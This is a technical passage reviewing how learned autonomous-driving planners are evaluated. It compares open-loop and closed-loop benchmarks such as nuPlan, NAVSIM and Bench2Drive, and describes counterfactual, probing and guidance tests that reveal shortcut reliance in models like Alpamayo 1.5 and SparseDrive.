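A builder can check for this leak by measuring the distance from each test frame to the nearest training frame and reporting the share within five metres. Splitting frames or drives at random won't remove the overlap, because cars keep returning to the same streets. Lilja and colleagues marked out regions on the map and assigned each whole region to training (70%), validation (15%) or testing (15%). They also kept the mix of neighbourhoods, weather and times of day similar across the three sets, because otherwise a drop in the score might come from more rain instead of new streets. About 1% of nuScenes frames still lay close to a training frame, near the borders between regions, and removing them made almost no difference.

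A company that plans to enter new cities should hold out whole cities for testing. Lilja and colleagues did this with several groupings, since the result depends on which city is held out. MapTRv2 averaged 21.4 on nuScenes and 45.5 on Argoverse 2. A taxi service that will only use streets it has already recorded needs this test less, though those streets will still change when road crews move the lanes.

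### Why open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree

Even with new streets and difficult scenes, an open-loop test can rank planners very differently from a test in which they drive. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of score on nuPlan, which combines 1,300 hours of recorded driving with a simulator. The planners received a correct map and a correct list of nearby objects, so perception errors did not affect the scores. The open-loop score measures how closely an eight-second plan matches the human driver's path and heading. The closed-loop score covers collisions, progress, comfort and staying on the road over 15 seconds of simulated driving. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

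| Planner | How it plans | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, with traffic that reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Small learned network | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned, without ego status | 64 | 72 |
| IDM | Hand-written rules | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules, with a learned end to the plan | 84 | 92 |

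PDM-Open had the best open-loop score without any information about other road users. Its only inputs were the centre line of its route and two seconds of ego history.

Part of the disagreement comes from where each plan begins. In an open-loop test, every plan begins at the human driver's position, but in simulation PDM-Open had to continue from wherever its last plan had left it. In one example, it was extending its own errors after half a second and later ran off the road. In a version without the centre line, ego history raised the open-loop score from 69 to 72 but lowered the closed-loop score from 51 to 38, as expected from a model that copies its own motion. PlanCNN, which doesn't use the car's own state, drove best of the purely learned planners.

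Displacement error also counts sensible alternatives as mistakes. Dauner and colleagues show that the rule-based IDM stayed safely on the road in the scenario where PDM-Open ran off it, yet IDM's open-loop score was low because it took a different lane from the human driver. If lanes are 3.5 metres wide, a perfect drive in the next lane has an error of about 3.5 metres at every point, roughly ten times the best averages on nuScenes.

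Because recorded traffic doesn't react, an open-loop test can't show whether a plan that cuts in front of another car would have forced the other driver to brake hard. A planner that never pulls into moving traffic may also pass a test lasting a few seconds, because the test ends before a queue forms behind it.

The closed-loop figures may also be biased, because nuPlan's simulated cars follow nearly the same driving rules as IDM. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that this may give IDM an unfair advantage. The human drivers' recorded paths scored 94 when the other cars also followed their recordings, but only 80 when those cars reacted.

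PDM-Hybrid is the clearest sign that the open-loop score can measure something irrelevant to driving. Dauner and colleagues built it by keeping the first two seconds of PDM-Closed's plan and letting a learned network adjust the rest. nuPlan's steering controller uses only those first two seconds, so the car drove exactly as before, yet the open-loop score doubled from 42 to 84. An early version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, which averaged open-loop and closed-loop scores.

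### The NAVSIM and Bench2Drive scores

NAVSIM replaces distance from the human's path with the PDM score, named after a rule-based planner called the Predictive Driver Model. The planner sees one recorded moment and commits itself to a four-second path. A simple simulation moves the car along the path while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. The score for that scene is

PDM score = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12.

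- **NC** is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 0 if it hits a road user.
- **DAC** is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 if it leaves it.
- **EP** is the car's progress along the route, as a share of what a rule-based planner estimates it could safely achieve.
- **TTC** is 0 if, at any moment, the car is too few seconds from hitting another vehicle at its current speed and heading. Otherwise it is 1.
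- **C** is 1 if acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, stay within comfortable limits.

Suppose a car follows a van too closely but drives smoothly, stays on the road and makes 80% of the possible progress. Its score is 1 × 1 × (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0 + 2 × 1) / 12 = 0.5. If it keeps a safe distance and makes 70% of the possible progress, its score is (3.5 + 5 + 2) / 12, or about 0.88. If it cuts a corner across the pavement, DAC is 0, which makes the whole score 0.

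The benchmark's score is the average of the individual scene scores. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against applying the scoring formula to each part's average instead. For TransFuser, a planner that uses cameras and lidar, this gives 80.1 rather than the correct 84.0, because a bad plan often loses points on several parts in the same scene, and multiplying the averages counts those failures more than once.

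*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that this is still an open-loop test despite the simulation, because the planner can't respond to the situations its path leads to. The first version of the score also doesn't account for traffic lights or stop signs.

Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator. It has 220 routes, which *iPad* (2025) puts at about 150 metres each, and every route contains a difficult situation such as a merge or a sudden need to brake. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, define its driving score as

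driving score = average over routes of (percentage of route completed × penalty for each infraction).

The penalty is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route after hitting another car and running a red light gets 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42. A car that gets stuck halfway without hitting anything gets 50, or 35 if it also gets a 0.70 penalty for running out of time. Since a stalled car can outscore one that crashed, the driving score is hard to interpret without the success rate, which counts only routes completed without an infraction.

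Two driving scores are comparable only if the same rules apply to both. Under CARLA's stricter rules, each instance of driving too slowly multiplies the score by 0.70, while under Bench2Drive's own rules, speed is reported separately. The planner Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 under CARLA's rules and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's. In *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), one trained model's score ranged from 69.5 to 74.3 when only its method of selecting a target speed changed.

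The camera-free check is just as useful in closed loop. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) tested a car that ignored its sensors, drove at a constant 5 metres per second and steered towards the next point on its route. On a common ten-route subset of Bench2Drive, it scored 48.57, close to VAD's 52.37 and UniAD's 53.42. It completed two of the ten routes without an infraction, while VAD and UniAD each completed three.

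Bench2Drive's default controller also helped UniAD steer. It often replaces the steering angle from the model's plan with an angle towards the next route point, in some scenarios for more than half of all frames. With this feature turned off, UniAD's score fell to 19.76 and it completed no routes cleanly, while VAD's score hardly changed. By repeatedly steering the car back to its route, the controller hides the accumulating errors that a closed-loop test is supposed to reveal. Anyone using Bench2Drive should turn this feature off and also run the constant-speed car.

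The route points were also about ten times farther ahead in the test than in the training data. Matching the distances raised UniAD's score to 26.06 and VAD's to 59.32, so a mismatch between training and test can make a planner look worse than it is. Bench2Drive's comfort score is also flawed, because it mostly measures how long a car stands still. Across eight models, the correlation between the score and time spent standing still was 0.97.

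### How well open-loop scores predict driving scores

A closed-loop test takes hours per model, so developers would like to know whether a quick open-loop score can replace it. Wang and colleagues compared the two using published results from 15 planners. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both scores rank the planners in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite and near 0 if they are unrelated.

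A useful measure of displacement error would have a correlation near −1 with the driving score, since lower error is supposed to mean better driving. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 for seven planners, and chance alone would produce one at least that strong 43% of the time. However, the figures in their table give −0.14. Even this weak negative correlation depends on TCP, which had the largest error and the lowest driving score. Without TCP the correlation is +0.37, which would mean that planners with larger errors tended to drive better. UniAD had the smallest error of the seven and the second-lowest driving score.

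The PDM score did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight planners.

| Planner | Bench2Drive driving score (rank) | PDM score (rank) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 | 89.2 (1st) | 92.0 (2nd) | 70% |
| DriveSuprim | 83.0 (2nd) | 93.5 (1st) | 60% |
| VADv2 | 76.2 (3rd) | 89.3 (4th) | 50% |
| Hydra-NeXt | 73.9 (4th) | 88.6 (5th) | 50% |
| SafeDrive | 66.8 (5th) | 91.6 (3rd) | 42% |
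| WoTE | 61.7 (6th) | 88.3 (6th) | 31% |
| Hydra-MDP | 60.0 (7th) | 86.5 (7th) | 30% |
| UniAD | 45.8 (8th) | 83.4 (8th) | 16% |

The two scores rank three pairs of models differently. SafeDrive has a higher PDM score than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2 but drives worse than both, and the order of DriveSuprim and SparseDriveV2 is also reversed.

Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's result to excessive caution, but their own data give some reason to doubt this. They argue that SafeDrive, which had the best marks for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping its distance, lost points in Bench2Drive for driving too slowly. However, its progress mark of 84.3 was higher than Hydra-NeXt's 81.8 and VADv2's 82.3, and the driving scores in this comparison follow the Bench2Drive rules, which do not deduct points for slow driving. SafeDrive may still have run out of time on some routes.

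Progress was the best single predictor of the driving score, with a correlation of 0.83, against 0.45 for avoiding collisions. Collisions still matter, but all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 for avoiding them, so that score varied too little to be a strong predictor.

The study covers only eight planners, which differ in their cameras, network size and training data as well as in how they plan. The same model's CARLA score can also vary by about five points between runs, which is more than the gap between some neighbours in the table. The high correlation depends heavily on the weak planners at the bottom. Among the five planners with the highest PDM scores, the correlation is only 0.6, and developers usually choose between candidates with similar scores. The study also shows only how well one test predicts a simulator's score, which may differ from performance on the road.

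The link between open-loop and closed-loop performance may be stronger when the planners have the same design. For *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo trained models of different sizes and let them drive in simulation. As training computation increased, open-loop error and closed-loop failures both fell along a power law, meaning that each doubling of computation cut the reducible part of the error by the same fraction. They conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes similar curves for planners trained by behaviour cloning on increasing numbers of scenes.

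A developer can therefore put some trust in the open-loop result when comparing a larger and a smaller version of one planner, but relying on it when the inputs change would be risky. When Dauner and colleagues added ego history to PDM-Open and changed nothing else, the open-loop and closed-loop scores moved in opposite directions. Adding training data isn't always safe either, since Codevilla and colleagues saw stalls become more common as they added training hours.

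### Testing recovery without a full simulator

The second version of NAVSIM uses a method called pseudo-simulation to test whether a planner can recover from a small error, without simulating a whole drive (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025, *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*). As in the first version, the planner starts by producing a four-second plan from a real recording, but nearby vehicles now react to the car.

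The test then gives the planner artificial images of what the cameras might have seen four seconds later from slightly different places. The researchers create these images in advance from a three-dimensional reconstruction of the recorded street. The starting points are spaced half a metre apart sideways, up to two metres on either side of where the human driver ended up, and five metres apart along the road. Each has a matching heading and a plausible recent history. A good planner would steer back from an off-centre start, while one that only extends its own motion would tend to stay off-centre.

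Scenes that begin close to the end of the planner's first plan count most. A scene that begins at distance d from that endpoint has a weight of exp(−d² / 2σ²), with σ² = 0.1. With distances in metres, a scene half a metre away has 29% of the weight of one at the endpoint, and a scene one metre away has less than 1%. The final result is the score for the first plan multiplied by the weighted average score for the later scenes, so a planner needs to do well in both stages.

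The extended score adds checks for traffic-light compliance, driving direction and lane keeping. It also ignores a violation, such as crossing the centre line to pass a parked lorry, if the human driver committed it in the same scene.

Cao and colleagues compared the method with closed-loop simulation for 83 planners. Its scores accounted for about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for the single-stage version, and it required a sixth as many interactions with the simulated environment as closed-loop simulation did. But these planners received correct maps and object positions instead of images, so the comparison supports the choice of starting points and weights but doesn't show that a camera-based planner reacts to the artificial images as it would to real ones.

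Waymo's WOD-E2E dataset uses human ratings to handle situations with more than one valid plan. Guan and colleagues class it as a test of rare situations that accounts for human preferences. If raters approve of a plan that passes an obstacle on the left, the planner can get credit for it even if the recorded driver waited. However, the ratings depend on what the raters notice, and a rating of a single plan can't show how the planner would correct its next mistake.

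### What each test can certify, and its cost

| Test | What a good result supports | What it can't certify | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera-free baseline | If it scores badly, the test requires information from the sensors | That a particular planner uses that information well | Very low: a small network on one processor |
| Test on held-out streets or cities | The model works where it can't rely on remembered streets | Performance in weather or traffic that the test lacks | Little computation, but models need retraining on the new division |
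| Displacement error | The plan resembles what the human did | Safety, sensible alternatives or recovery from errors | Very low: no simulator |
| PDM score | A four-second plan is safe among recorded traffic | Recovery, reactions from traffic or obeying traffic lights | Low: a 450 GB download, and repeat runs give identical scores |
| Pseudo-simulation | The planner can recover from small deviations | Long chains of errors | Moderate: someone must reconstruct and check each scene, but only once |
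| Human-rated plans | People find the plan acceptable in a rare situation | What happens after the plan begins | Raters' time for every scene |
| Bench2Drive | The planner can complete short, difficult routes from its own positions | Driving on real roads, since the images and traffic are simulated | High: hours per model, with repeated runs |

A team can run the quick tests on every version of a planner and keep closed-loop simulation for the versions it might use. The simulation should include the constant-speed car and several runs of each candidate. Scores differ by about five points between runs, so a single result of 76 against 74 is no reason to prefer one planner. The 220 standard routes also may not include situations that would reveal the mistakes the builder predicted from the list of suspect cues. To test whether the car will stay put after a light turns green, for example, the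 team needs routes on which the car has to stop at a red light and set off again. Fail2Drive, a separate CARLA benchmark, covers unfamiliar situations.

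## Finding out which inputs the trained model depends on

Li and colleagues changed a whole input channel when they gave VAD blank images. A whole channel is the easiest kind of input to change. The next steps are to change single objects, then examine what the network represents internally and repeat the test in closed loop.

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) took all of these steps with NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*. They found that the model often plans to drive into a stationary obstacle, even though a simple classifier can detect the obstacle almost perfectly from the model's internal representation.

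### Removing one input channel at a time

The tester runs the planner on a scene with its full input, then again without the cameras, without the ego history and without each of the other channels in turn. One way to measure the effect is to compare scores:

relative change = (score with the altered input − normal score) / |normal score|.

*Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to Impromptu-VLA, which receives one front-camera image and a text description of the car's motion over the last three seconds. Removing the image raised the model's displacement error on nuScenes by 7.1%, from 0.311 to 0.333 metres. In NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator for dangerous situations, it lowered the safety score by 14.6%, from 1.555 to 1.328. A better model's score might have fallen further, since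 Impromptu-VLA already collided in 76.6% of the scenarios with the image.

A plan can change without changing its score. For example, a plan that shifts from 0.3 metres left of the human driver's path to 0.3 metres right of it has moved 0.6 metres, but its displacement error is the same. Cercola and colleagues avoided this by comparing the plans with each other. They averaged six sampled paths for each version of the input and took the root-mean-square distance between the two averages, separately along and across the direction of travel.

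On 120 ordinary clips, removing ego history shifted the planned positions along the road about ten times as far as blanking the cameras did. On another 120 clips that NVIDIA had marked as unusual, such as those with work zones or dense pedestrian traffic, it shifted them about 12 times as far. The difference mostly disappeared for sideways shifts, so the model relies on its cameras much more for steering than for speed.

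The ratio alone doesn't prove that the model has learned a shortcut. A planner that can't distinguish a current speed of 5 metres per second from one of 15 could misjudge the car's position 6.4 seconds later by 64 metres, however well it uses its cameras. If nothing in a clip requires braking, a good planner may choose much the same speed without camera input. The ratio is worrying only if the model also fails to slow down for a real hazard.

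Another difficulty is that a blank image is unfamiliar to the model. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) shows that blacking out part of an image skews a classifier's predictions and interferes with its use of the remaining parts. Results from He and colleagues suggest a similar problem in driving. Shrinking the image by 90% and enlarging it again cut the closed-loop score by 31.5%, more than twice the loss from removing the image. Shuffling large blocks of the image raised the score by 8.0%. If the score depended only on how much information the model had lost, removing the image should have lowered it the most.

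A large change in the plan after blanking the image is therefore ambiguous, because the model may have depended on the image or the blank itself may have disrupted it. A small change is easier to interpret, since the model evidently didn't need the image. To reduce the ambiguity, a tester can also replace the image with noise and with an ordinary image from another scene at the same speed, much as Lee swapped commands between frames in the drone test. Vision transformers process an image as a set of patches, so the tester can leave patches out instead of blackening them. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* found that this substantially reduces the bias that blackening introduces.

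### Removing or inserting one object

The next step uses a matched pair of scenes that differ in one object. If Xₜ is the car's planned position at time t with the object present and X′ₜ is its position without it, the plan displacement is

F = average over t of ‖Xₜ − X′ₜ‖.

*Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) was an early large test of this kind. It used forecasting models, which predict where a car will go, instead of planners. Five people labelled each scene in a set of Waymo recordings, marking every road user who might influence how the Waymo car drove. The researchers kept the 13% of road users marked by at least one labeller and deleted the rest.

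For a model called MultiPath++, the average prediction error barely changed, rising from 0.376 to 0.395 metres. But the error rose in some scenes and fell in others, and the average size of the change in a scene was 0.141 metres, or 37.5% of the original average error. Across the models, this percentage was between 25% and 38%.

Roelofs and colleagues recognised that an almost empty road might itself be unfamiliar to the models. When they deleted only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones, the average change across models fell from 0.131 to 0.051 metres. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) raises another problem. People labelled the road users one at a time, but the test removed them in groups, and road users who don't matter individually may matter together.

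Removing one object at a time can also miss causes. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) gives the example of a car waiting to turn left while two others approach. Removing either approaching car changes nothing, because the other still blocks the turn, so both look irrelevant. Its method instead starts with an empty road and adds one object at a time, which shows that either car alone is enough to make the turning car wait.

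Adding objects to an empty road has the opposite weakness: it can miss objects that matter only in combination. An oncoming car in its own lane may matter only because a parked lorry forces the planner over the centre line, and a test without the lorry would miss the car's effect. It is safer to test by both adding and removing objects, and to remove suspicious pairs together.

#### How large a change has to be

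Some planners change their plans for no good reason, so a tester needs to know how much a plan varies when nothing relevant has changed. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, measured this for PlanT 2.0, a planner that receives a correct list of objects from the CARLA simulator. They reordered the list without changing its contents. In 99% of cases, the planned speed changed by no more than 2.0 metres per second and the path by no more than 1.5 metres. They then counted an object as relevant if removing it gave a value of R above 1, where

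R = max(change in planned speed / 2.0 m/s, average path displacement / 1.5 m).

If removing a van raises the planned speed by 3 metres per second and moves the path by 0.3 metres, R is 1.5 and the van counts as relevant. These thresholds are high, so the test can miss weaker influences.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez used this measure to check a popular shortcut for testers, which is to treat the network's attention weights as a guide to what its plan depends on. These weights control how much information from each object the network mixes into the plan. In more than 80,000 scenes, they worked well only in simple cases. The best method found the relevant object 98.3% of the time when there was one on a straight single-lane road, but only 48.6% of the relevant objects when there were two on a straight multi-lane road. With stricter settings, when it picked out a single object on the single-lane road,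 that object was relevant only 27.9% of the time.

Moving or removing parts of an obstacle can reveal which part triggers a manoeuvre. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) tested a planner this way on simulated roadworks. The planner still swerved when they moved the roadworks to the opposite lane, but it didn't react when they removed the cones and left the warning sign in the road. Although it scored 92.4 on Bench2Drive, it had learned to swerve in response to cones in either lane.

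#### Removing a pedestrian from real images

When a planner works from camera images, the tester has to edit the images and check that the edit worked. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) erased pedestrians from real frames and filled in the background. A separate object detector found the pedestrian in every original image but in only 8.5% of the edited ones. The researchers also pasted similar patches onto empty road to test whether the planners were reacting to traces of the editing. These patches had only 5–17% of the effect of removing a pedestrian.

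They tested six released planners, including Alpamayo 1.5. They also darkened the images to resemble night while leaving the pedestrian visible. A response counted as avoidance only if the pedestrian's presence moved the plan by at least half a metre and increased the clearance by at least half a metre. Where they had a darkened version of the image, the pedestrian also had to move the plan more than the darkening did.

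In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian in view came within a metre of where the pedestrian would be. Putting the pedestrian in view led to genuine avoidance in only 15 of these cases (1.9%). Most of the recorded cars were stationary, so the researchers created many of the cases by setting the planners' speed input to 4 or 8 metres per second. The changed speeds could have disrupted the planning, but the result was similar at the recorded speeds, with one avoidance in 53 cases.

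On a separate set of frames, darkening the images changed every planner's path more than removing the pedestrian did. Yang and colleagues treat the darkening as irrelevant to driving, which is debatable because a careful driver may slow down at night. However, three planners sped up when the images were darkened, including DiffusionDrive, which sped up by 37%.

Matched pairs also show why a low collision rate can be misleading. At 8 metres per second, DiffusionDrive's plans hit the pedestrian in 7.6% of cases when the pedestrian was visible and 9.2% when the pedestrian was erased. Both rates were low mainly because the plans covered only half the distance that human drivers travelled. Retraining the model to make faster progress could remove this protection.

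These tests need different amounts of data. Yang and colleagues estimate that 14 frames are enough to show that darkening has a greater effect than the pedestrian. For most planners, it takes between 57 and 1,326 frames to show any response to danger, because few frames require a reaction.

#### Alpamayo 1.5 and the stationary obstacle

Cercola and colleagues built their matched pairs in CARLA, so they could remove an obstacle without leaving traces of image editing. The main set had 144 scenes, each with one of six kinds of obstacle 8 to 30 metres ahead in the car's lane. The empty versions used the same place, camera views and ego history. They measured footprint intrusion, the share of sampled paths on which the car's outline would overlap the obstacle's. The rate was 58.1% on the main set and 65.0% on a further 91 scenes at new sites.

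Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the obstacle. When the obstacle was 8 metres away, most of the model's plans slowed almost to a stop but still entered the obstacle's footprint. Some of these collisions were unavoidable because a large vehicle at that distance left no room to stop. At 12 metres the car could have stopped, but every scene still had plans that entered the footprint.

A low intrusion rate can also be misleading. When Cercola and colleagues gave another model, VaVAM, the same frame repeatedly instead of video, its intrusion rate fell to zero, but only because its planned paths were too short to reach the obstacle. Testers should therefore also record the length of the planned path on the matching empty road. The researchers also tested Senna, a model that outputs decisions in words. It chose to slow or stop in 12% of scenes whether or not the obstacle was there.

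### Separating spurious influence from legitimate influence

A matched pair shows that an object affects the plan, but not whether it should do so. For example, a planner might brake as hard for a mailbox beside the road as for a car ahead. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for telling these cases apart in a trained planner without retraining it.

The method begins with an influence score. It removes each object i from the planner's internal list, measures how far the plan moves and divides by the largest movement that any object in the scene causes:

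Iᵢ = ‖plan with all objects − plan without object i‖ / largest such change.

It then gives each object a physics-based relevance score, which doesn't depend on the planner's training data:

ρᵢ = detection confidence × max(path relevance, urgency) × class weight.

Path relevance is the overlap between the car's driving corridor and the object's current and predicted positions. Urgency rises from 0 to 1 as the time to a possible collision gets shorter. The class weight is higher for road users such as pedestrians.

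The two scores combine into a measure of suspicious reliance:

PCRᵢ = Iᵢ × (1 − ρᵢ) × (1 + λσᵢ).

σᵢ measures how much the object's influence varies between conditions such as sun and rain, and λ sets the weight of that variation. If ρᵢ is 0.6 or more, PCRᵢ is zero, so the method never flags an object that could plausibly affect the drive. It flags any other object with a PCRᵢ above 0.5.

To test the method, Guo and colleagues created 400 artificial scenes and a simple planner with known faults. The planner correctly braked for vehicles and pedestrians in its way, but it also braked for mailboxes in all weather and for billboards when it was sunny. The test did not use the σ term because it requires measuring the same object repeatedly in different conditions.

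| Object | Influence I | Physics score ρ | I × (1 − ρ) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead or cutting in | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.17 | Protected, because ρ is above 0.6 |
| Pedestrian | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.13 | Protected, because ρ is above 0.6 |
| Tree | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Not flagged |
| Mailbox | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.79 | Flagged |
| Billboard | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 | Below the threshold on average, but its influence is concentrated in sunny scenes |

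Of the objects that CADET flagged, 95% were spurious (its precision), and it flagged 89% of all the spurious objects (its recall). Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.92. Flagging objects by influence alone had a slightly higher recall of 92%, but its precision was 34% because it also flagged the vehicles and pedestrians that the planner was right to brake for. Its F1 score was 0.50.

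The benchmark suits the method because most of the planted shortcuts are objects outside the car's path, which the physics score is designed to detect. CADET would have more trouble with a planner that brakes for a pedestrian only when a pushchair is nearby, because the pedestrian has a high physics score. It also doesn't check cues that aren't objects, such as ego history.

#### A test that a method passes by construction

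Guo and colleagues also tested whether ignoring the flagged objects made the planner more stable. An obvious way to test this is to delete all objects with a low physics score and see whether the plan changes. But a method that has already masked all of these objects will get a perfect score of 1.00, because the test has nothing left to delete. This would happen even if the planner had never relied on any of them.

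Their alternative was to insert a new irrelevant object and run the whole procedure with and without it. The original planner's stability was 0.82 on this test, compared with 0.97 for CADET and 0.99 for masking every object with a low physics score. The last method still scored highest, but it masked 67% of all objects, while CADET masked 13%. Anyone reporting stability should also report the share of objects masked.

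#### The SparseDrive audit

Guo and colleagues then applied CADET to SparseDrive, a released planner that represents each detected object separately. They removed 4,016 objects, one at a time, from 81 nuScenes frames. Removing an object with a high physics score changed the plan by an average of 0.046, relative to the size of the plan, while removing one with a low score changed it by 0.005. SparseDrive therefore depended mostly on relevant objects.

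In an average frame, however, the most influential irrelevant object changed the plan by 0.048, about as much as a typical relevant object. Guo and colleagues interpret this as occasional severe reliance on spurious cues. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem because it is between the largest of many irrelevant effects and the average relevant effect.

CADET flagged 1.63 objects per frame. Masking them changed SparseDrive's average displacement error from 0.89 to 0.96 metres and its collision rate from 0% to 0.08%. Guo and colleagues conclude that displacement error can't detect changes in what a planner relies on, which fits VAD's result with blank images. But the change may also be small because the flagged objects had little effect on driving, and error may have risen slightly because some of them were useful. Only a closed-loop test could settle this, and the researchers leave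 that to future work.

An object that seems irrelevant now may matter a few seconds later, as when a parked car pulls out or a child on the pavement runs into the road. The physics score includes a short motion forecast, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the method sometimes flags a slow, distant vehicle before it cuts in. A tester can reduce such mistakes by watching the next few seconds of the recording before calling a flagged object spurious. A car on the road can't look ahead this way, so masking flagged objects while driving is much riskier than using the flags to look for faults.

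### Reading the hazard from the model's representation

If a planner doesn't avoid an obstacle, it may have failed to detect the obstacle or failed to act on it. To help tell these apart, a tester can train a probe, usually a linear classifier, to predict from the network's internal values whether the obstacle is there. The planner doesn't change during this training.

Cercola and colleagues trained a probe to detect obstacles from the part of Alpamayo 1.5 that represents the camera images, before the model combines them with ego history. Its AUC was 0.998, meaning that a randomly chosen scene with an obstacle would score higher than a randomly chosen empty scene 99.8% of the time. Unlike the tests above, this one doesn't measure a change in the plan, so its result has to be compared with the intrusion rate for the same scenes.

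A probe can read information that the model doesn't use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this with language models in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In some training sets, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. Probes could still identify tense about 82% of the time, the same as for a network trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the word representations the networks started with. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) gives the same warning about probes in driving research.

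Cercola and colleagues accept this limit and use the probe only as evidence that the information is available. Even that evidence needs qualification, because an object ahead was always a hazard in their CARLA pairs, so the probe could succeed by detecting any object. The probe stopped working on images from the AlpaSim simulator, which reconstructs real recordings. After it was retrained on those images, it could tell a vehicle from an empty road more easily than a stopped vehicle from a moving one. The model may therefore represent the presence of a vehicle more clearly than the need to brake for it.

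A probe also needs a baseline, since it may learn to recognise the obstacle on its own instead of reading information already encoded in the planner. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* handles this by training a second probe on the planner's raw input and counting only the improvement over it. Another check is to train a probe on meaningless labels. If it does well on those too, a high score on the real labels is weak evidence that the planner encodes the obstacle.

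Testing whether the planner uses the information requires changing that information inside the network. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property from a language model's representation and measures the effect on the model's main task. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* instead edits a planner's representation of where another vehicle is going, for example by placing the vehicle in the planner's path. The planned path changed in 36 of 59 cases for a behaviour-cloning model, 37 of 58 for one trained by trial and error in simulation and 40 of 64 for a forecasting model. But the researchers measured these changes with another probe and didn't let the car drive the new path, so the edits may affect actual driving less often.

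### Repeating the test in closed loop

A plan that runs into an obstacle 30 metres away may not lead to a collision, because the planner could correct it as the car gets closer. The tester therefore needs to run the matched pair as two drives and compare collisions and the smallest gap between the car and the obstacle.

Cercola and colleagues first placed a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead in 24 AlpaSim scenes. The share of drives with a frontal collision rose from about one in four to about four in five. Of the 18 scenes the model had driven without a frontal collision, 13 ended in one with the vehicle added. Gentle braking of 0.35 to 1.4 metres per second squared would still have been enough to avoid a collision when the vehicle was 8 to 24 metres away. Repeating the unedited drives produced no comparable increase, so random variation doesn't explain the result.

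Because the added vehicle might still have looked unnatural, the researchers ran a stricter test using a vehicle that was already driving ahead in the recording. In one version it continued as recorded, and in the other it stopped at a place it had passed through in the recording. In 24 of the 38 scenes tested, the car had to brake to avoid a collision. Alpamayo 1.5 slowed by about 2 metres per second compared with the first version but still hit the stopped vehicle in 13 of those 24 scenes. It never hit the vehicle that kept moving.

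These figures make it unlikely that the failure is just a result of scoring a single plan. They aren't estimates of how often the model would crash on real roads, because the researchers chose scenes that required braking and the images came from a simulator.

Closed-loop tests can also reveal reliance on other traffic. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* removed other vehicles from 10,000 simulated scenes, which should have made driving easier. Instead, the paper's models went off the road more often and made less progress towards their goals. They may have been using traffic to locate the road, or they may have been trained on too few empty roads. The effect was smaller in models with more training data, which would fit either explanation.

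### Steering the planner with the obstacle's position

Alpamayo 1.5 might also hit obstacles because it can't produce a suitable braking plan. To rule this out, Cercola and colleagues gave it the missing information while it was generating the path. The model starts with random noise and turns it into a path over several steps, using a method called flow matching. The researchers added a correction to each step:

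new path = current path + model's usual step − η × gradient of E.

E is a penalty that rises when the path goes beyond a safe stopping point. It also penalises reversing and sudden changes in acceleration. The gradient shows how to change the path to reduce the penalty, and η sets the strength of the correction. The model's weights stay the same. If a 4-metre-long obstacle is centred 20 metres ahead, the car's front is 4 metres ahead of the point that the plan tracks, and the safety margin is 1 metre, the safe stopping point is 20 − 2 − 4 − 1 = 13 metres ahead.

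When the model was given the obstacle's exact position and size, intrusion fell from 58.1% to 14.5% at the original sites and from 65.0% to 6.0% at the new ones. All the remaining cases at the original sites were at 8 metres, where the car sometimes had no room to stop. In closed-loop tests, collisions in the 24 scenes that required braking fell from 13 to zero. The model can therefore produce safe braking plans, and the fault lies in how it uses its visual input.

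This experiment diagnoses a problem but doesn't provide a finished safety system. The correction was on throughout the closed-loop drives, so they don't show whether the car would also brake when it shouldn't. The median gap to the stopped vehicle was 18 metres, more than a human driver would usually leave.

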